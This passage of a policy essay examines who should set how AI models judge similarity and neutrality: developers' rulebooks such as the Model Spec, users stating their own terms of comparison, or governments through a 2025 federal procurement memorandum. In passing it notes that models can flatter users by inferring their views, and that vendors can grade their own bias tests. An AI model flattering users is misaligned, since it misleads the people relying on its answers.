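OpenAI can reply that it delegates a great deal and invites criticism. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) favours AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape", and Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that the company is asking the public where they disagree with the new balance. But the company can ignore the answers, and Kirk and colleagues argue more generally that effective participation requires "being asked and being heard".

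A rulebook also describes only the distances a developer wants. Anthropic warns that Claude's outputs might not always follow the constitution, and Constantin quotes OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. In OpenAI's own compliance test, its later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s.

A model extends the examples in a rulebook to new cases by resemblance, so the choice of examples matters. Mowshowitz complains that several principles already settle many of the new examples in the Spec, so those examples don't teach the model how to handle hard cases. Easy examples leave the boundary unclear, as they did for the two groups who disagreed about the hens. If a company published divisive examples with its verdicts and reasons, outsiders would learn far more about where it draws the line.

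### Users who name the respect of comparison

Users know what they want to compare and why. A car dealer and a town planner can each ask for the kind of similarity they need without having to persuade the other. The PRISM result that no model was the favourite of a majority also supports letting users decide. Each PRISM participant also wrote a short "constitution" of two to five sentences on how an AI should behave, and *PRISM-X* (2026) uses the dataset to study fine-tuning for individual users.

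One practical obstacle is that embedding models that accept an instruction still follow it badly, as the low scores on instructed search showed. Another is that people's general statements are an imperfect guide to their choices. In PRISM, participants said how important qualities such as creativity and factual accuracy were, but their answers correlated only weakly with the weight they gave those qualities when explaining their choice of a model. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the design of the task may be partly responsible, but a system that relied only on the written constitution would often misjudge the person who wrote it.

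A system might instead infer from past conversations the respect in which texts should count as similar, though it could then flatter its users. Newsroom America reports that under the new Spec, users can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer one from what it thinks they want to hear. The Spec text that Mowshowitz quotes also warns against the model privately deciding what someone "really" wants. The model may point out consequences the user has overlooked, but should not treat its prediction of the user's later view as a decision already made.

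The more serious objection is that many comparisons affect someone else. A landlord who asks for applicants "similar to my current tenants" has said how to compare them, and may be doing so to exclude an ethnic group. Defenders of user choice can accept that users should decide when a comparison mainly concerns their own work, and that other people's claims should limit them when it doesn't. The Spec does roughly this, but the company that wrote it then again decides which comparisons fall into each group.

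### Governments

A government can force companies to act on complaints they would otherwise ignore, and in a democracy voters can remove that government. Dwork and colleagues had a regulator in mind when they asked who might impose a fairness metric. The risk is that a government will call its own position neutral.

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The budget director's guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), tells federal agencies how to apply it. Language models that agencies buy must meet two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological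 judgements into a model's outputs, unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them.

The memorandum is narrower than the order's title suggests, since it covers what agencies buy and not what companies sell to the public. It exempts national security systems, though it encourages compliance there too. Under the memorandum, agencies should make its requirements a condition of payment, so they can end a contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles* lists it as in force since March 2026 and due to lapse in December 2027 unless the budget director extends it. A company that sells the same model to everyone may still adjust it for all its customers to keep the government's business.

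Neutrality requires someone to judge which requests are similar enough to deserve the same treatment, and the memorandum doesn't make that judgement. At a minimum, agencies must ask a vendor for its acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model, guides for users and a way to report biased outputs. They may also ask for the results and methods of the vendor's own bias tests, and Vought gives prompt pairs on political topics as an example. The vendor can therefore write the pairs, choose the grader and report the score, as Anthropic did with its mirrored political prompts. Hickok (2026) objects that the policy lets vendors evaluate themselves and subjects existing contracts to weak scrutiny.

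This restraint is defensible because a government that wrote the official list of matching political requests would directly control the definition of balance. But it leaves the developer to decide what neutrality means, even though the demand for it is public. The memorandum also doesn't rank its two principles, which can conflict when the evidence favours one of two opposed requests.

Companies that sell abroad have to follow several governments' regulations. Under the memorandum, American agencies may ask a vendor to disclose any change it made to comply with another government's regulations, so officials can notice when another country's standard has shaped a model. The vendor doesn't have to show how those changes affected the model's answers.
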